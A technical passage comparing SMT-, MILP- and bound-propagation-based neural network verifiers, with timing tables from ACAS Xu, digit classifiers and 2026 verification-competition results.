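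Planet and reluBaB are the most useful pair to compare because they split cases and relax each ReLU in the same way. Planet builds its approximation of the network once, while reluBaB rebuilds it for every case. reluBaB did much better on ACAS Xu, which Bunel and colleagues attribute to its tighter bounds. An SMT solver could also recompute its bounds.

The ranking changed on Ehlers's much shallower network for predicting vehicle collisions. Most methods solved each of the 500 queries in about ten seconds. Planet, Reluplex and the MILP encoding were extremely fast, while reluBaB was much slower, presumably because its extra work on each case no longer saved time overall.

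The tools also differed in ways unrelated to the formalism. Reluplex and Planet are written in C++ and use GLPK, a free linear programming solver, whereas the new methods are written in Python and use Gurobi.

### "Two to three orders of magnitude"

Tjeng and colleagues report that MIPVerify, which uses MILP, was two to three orders of magnitude faster than the SMT-based Reluplex. The networks were small classifiers of handwritten digits, with two or three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each. The task was to find the smallest change to an image that makes the network classify it as a chosen wrong digit.

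MILP suits this kind of optimisation task. If Reluplex needed ten yes/no queries per image to narrow down the answer, those queries alone could account for one order of magnitude. Tjeng and colleagues also took Reluplex's times from a 2018 paper by Weng and colleagues instead of running Reluplex on their own machine.

Their other experiments show how much running times vary within MILP. They removed one optimisation at a time from MIPVerify and measured the mean time per image on a larger digit classifier:

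| Version of MIPVerify | Mean time per image |
|---|---|
| complete | 3.52 s |
| slow, tight bounds computed for every unit | 7.77 s |
| bounds computed over all images, not the neighbourhood under test | 57.96 s |
| one constant M for both sides of each ReLU | 4,598.15 s |

The last version replaces a ReLU's lower and upper bounds with the larger of the two in absolute value, as several earlier MILP verifiers did. If a unit's input lies between −10 and 1, for example, the constraint h ≤ a becomes h ≤ 10a. This change made verification about 1,300 times slower, which is more than the reported gap between MIPVerify and Reluplex. Most of the extra time went into computing bounds before the main search started.

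The underlying solver also affects solving time. Replacing Gurobi with GLPK raised the mean time from 3.52 to 35.78 seconds, and GLPK reached the time limit on almost 4% of the images. Reluplex used GLPK and MIPVerify used Gurobi, so part of the difference in their solving times may come from the solver.

Reluplex beat one MILP encoding on ACAS Xu and lost to another on handwritten digits, which would be hard to explain if the choice between SMT and MILP decided the outcome. Both comparisons are therefore between implementations.

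### What makes a network slow to verify

The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to the time. Tjeng and colleagues verified these digit classifiers for changes of at most 0.1 per pixel:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| small convolutional, trained with proven bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.52 s |
| small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 135.74 s |
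| large convolutional, trained with proven bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 46.33 s |
| one hidden layer, trained with proven bounds | 500 | 298 | 312.43 s |

A ReLU is unstable if it can be both active and inactive within the allowed inputs. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one takes almost 40 times as long as the other. The network with the fewest ReLUs is the slowest, because more than half of its ReLUs may be unstable.

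Setting small weights to zero can also reduce solving time. In the network with one hidden layer, Tjeng and colleagues did this to the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's. The mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the error on test images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

Robustness queries for images often have few unstable ReLUs because they cover tiny neighbourhoods. On the first network in the table, MIPVerify settled over 95% of the images without branching. Solving time for such queries depends mainly on how quickly the tool can compute tight bounds for thousands of units. Whether the search learns clauses or follows numerical bounds makes little difference, because there is almost no search.

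The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 ReLUs each, but some of their properties cover large parts of the input space, where many units are unstable. Splitting the input range is still practical, because there are only five inputs and a few cuts in each direction make every region small and stabilise many ReLUs at once. An image network has hundreds or thousands of inputs, so halving the range of one pixel achieves very little.

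The 2026 competition results fit this explanation. PyRAT, which can split inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones, solved three more ACAS Xu instances than NeuralSAT. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of image classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 137 of 200 instances and PyRAT solved 119. CORA entered both benchmarks. It solved 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances but does not appear in the CIFAR-100 results.

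### ACAS Xu in 2026

The competition's ACAS Xu benchmark checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 instances. Each has a limit of 116 seconds, so that the whole benchmark fits into six hours. Of the 186 properties, 139 are true and 47 are false:

| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 |
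| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 179 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 177 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 |

NeuralSAT, the DPLL(T) tool, proved every true property. The three instances it missed all had counterexamples, so these results are no evidence that SMT-style search is worse at proofs.

SuperSimple is a basic tool that its developer entered as a baseline. It runs an adversarial attack, then tries bound propagation, and stops if neither succeeds. It solved half the instances without ever splitting a case, so the choice of search method can only matter for the other half.

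The progress is large compared with Reluplex, which solved 149 of 188 queries in two hours, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from better algorithms. Reluplex ran on a single core, while α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each had 32 virtual processors and a GPU. The two sets of queries also differ slightly.

The same four tools led the regular track as a whole. Out of a possible 2,400 points, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0, Vibecheck 2,278.6, PyRAT 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT 1,725.5. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools are again those that combine bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound.

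The ranking needs some care:

- Teams choose among machines of equal cost. The top four all chose the same type, but nnenum, for instance, ran on a machine with more processors and no GPU.
- Teams also choose their tools' settings. NNV's developers adapt its approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's say that theirs needs no tuning.
- A tool gets the same points for an answer after one second as for one after 115 seconds, so the scores don't measure speed within the limit.

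NeuralSAT also had 94 results that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. None of them was on ACAS Xu. Eight were on SoundnessBench, which contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, and 86 were on safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers. At 150 points each, the 86 penalties cancelled all the points NeuralSAT had earned on safeNLP. If those 86 results had counted as unsolved, NeuralSAT would have finished just ahead of PyRAT. The ranking of these two tools therefore reflects reliability on safeNLP more than search speed.

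### Bounds with adjustable slopes

Today's leading tools don't fit clearly into either the SMT or the MILP category. For example, α,β-CROWN mainly uses linear bound propagation, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and passes these lines through the network. For h1 = max(0, x) with x between −2 and 2, the upper line is (x + 2)/2, as in the MILP relaxation. The lower line can be α·x for any α between 0 and 1.

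The choice of α can make a large difference. Suppose we want a lower bound on the toy output y1 = h1 + h2. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two units,

y1 ≥ α₁·x − α₂·x = (α₁ − α₂)·x.

If the slopes α₁ and α₂ are 1 and 0, the lower bound on y1 is only −2. If the slopes are equal, the bound is 0, which is the true minimum. α,β-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step optimisation used to train networks. Any slopes in the allowed range give a valid bound, so the tool can stop whenever the bound is good enough.

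When bounds alone don't settle the query, the tool branches on ReLU phases and includes the chosen phases in the bounds, which is what the β in its name refers to. These steps are mostly matrix operations, so a GPU can process many cases at once. The simplex method is much harder to run in parallel.

### Borrowing from SMT and MILP

α,β-CROWN still uses a MILP solver on some smaller networks, with bounds from its own propagation in place of the looser ones from interval arithmetic. Bright can similarly pass some of its cases to a MILP solver. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, MILP and a branch-and-bound search on the GPU. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and it came second.

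NeuralSAT keeps the clause learning of an SMT solver, but its theory solver computes bounds on an abstraction of the network and uses Gurobi to solve the linear programs.

Clause learning also has a counterpart in MILP. In the toy query, the SMT solver learned that h1 can't be active while h2 is inactive. With the binary variables a and b for the two units, the same fact is the linear constraint

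a + (1 − b) ≤ 1,

or simply a ≤ b. It excludes a = 1 with b = 0 and allows the other three combinations. A technique in α,β-CROWN called BICCOS derives such constraints from branches that the search has already ruled out. It does for branch and bound what learned clauses do for SMT, and it also cuts off fractional solutions, such as a = 0.7 with b = 0.2.

### Many small MILPs

A MILP solver can treat only some of the ReLUs exactly. Tjeng and colleagues point out that one can restrict some of the binary variables to whole numbers and let the rest take fractions, which gives bounds that are valid but may be looser. In the earlier toy example with x between −1 and 1, where the full relaxation gave a bound of 2 instead of 1, restricting only a to whole numbers gives 1.5. That would be enough to prove that y1 stays below 1.6, with half as many binary variables.

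Liao and colleagues built a verifier on this idea in 2025. It first runs α,β-CROWN with a short time limit to handle the easy instances, then solves many small partial MILPs for the rest instead of running a few large searches. The difficulty is choosing which few ReLUs to give a binary variable. Their method uses the solution of the relaxed problem for the particular bound it wants to improve, and it needs about a sixth as many binary variables as earlier methods for the same accuracy.

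Liao and colleagues report that this reduced the number of undecided instances by up to 40%, leaving between 8% and 15% undecided. The average time per instance ranged from 46 to 417 seconds on convolutional networks with up to two million parameters. MILP therefore remains useful as one component of a verifier for networks far too large for a complete encoding.

### Does the property's logical form matter?

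None of these comparisons varies only the logical form of the property. The ACAS Xu properties have different forms, but they also cover different regions and networks. Property 7, for example, has an "or" in its query and covers the entire input range. If a tool is slow on this property, the cause may be the large input range rather than the "or".

Queries with the same form can take very different times to solve. For a 2026 benchmark of image classifiers, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness queries per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. One architecture appeared in two versions, trained for changes of 2/255 and 8/255 per pixel. The queries for both versions have the same "or" over the nine wrong labels, but α,β-CROWN reached the time limit on 1,433 queries for the first version and 132 for the second.

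Rewriting the network can also change the time, even if its function stays the same. If x lies between 0.5 and 2, the stable unit max(0, x) always equals x, and so does

1 + max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x),

which contains two unstable units. Relusplitter, another 2026 benchmark, applies this kind of change to existing networks to make their properties harder to verify. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its instances, NeuralSAT 108 and PyRAT 94. The set mixes original and rewritten networks with different time limits, so these totals don't show how much each rewriting cost.

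A fair test of logical form would keep the network, input region, tool, machine and margin the same. The margin matters because Bunel and colleagues found that every method takes much longer on properties that are only just true or only just false. The simplest way to run such a test is to write one condition in two equivalent forms. Property 8 already provides such a pair, since the two clauses of four atoms and the three groups of two atoms have the same solutions. Any consistent difference in a verifier's running time on the two forms would come from the form alone.
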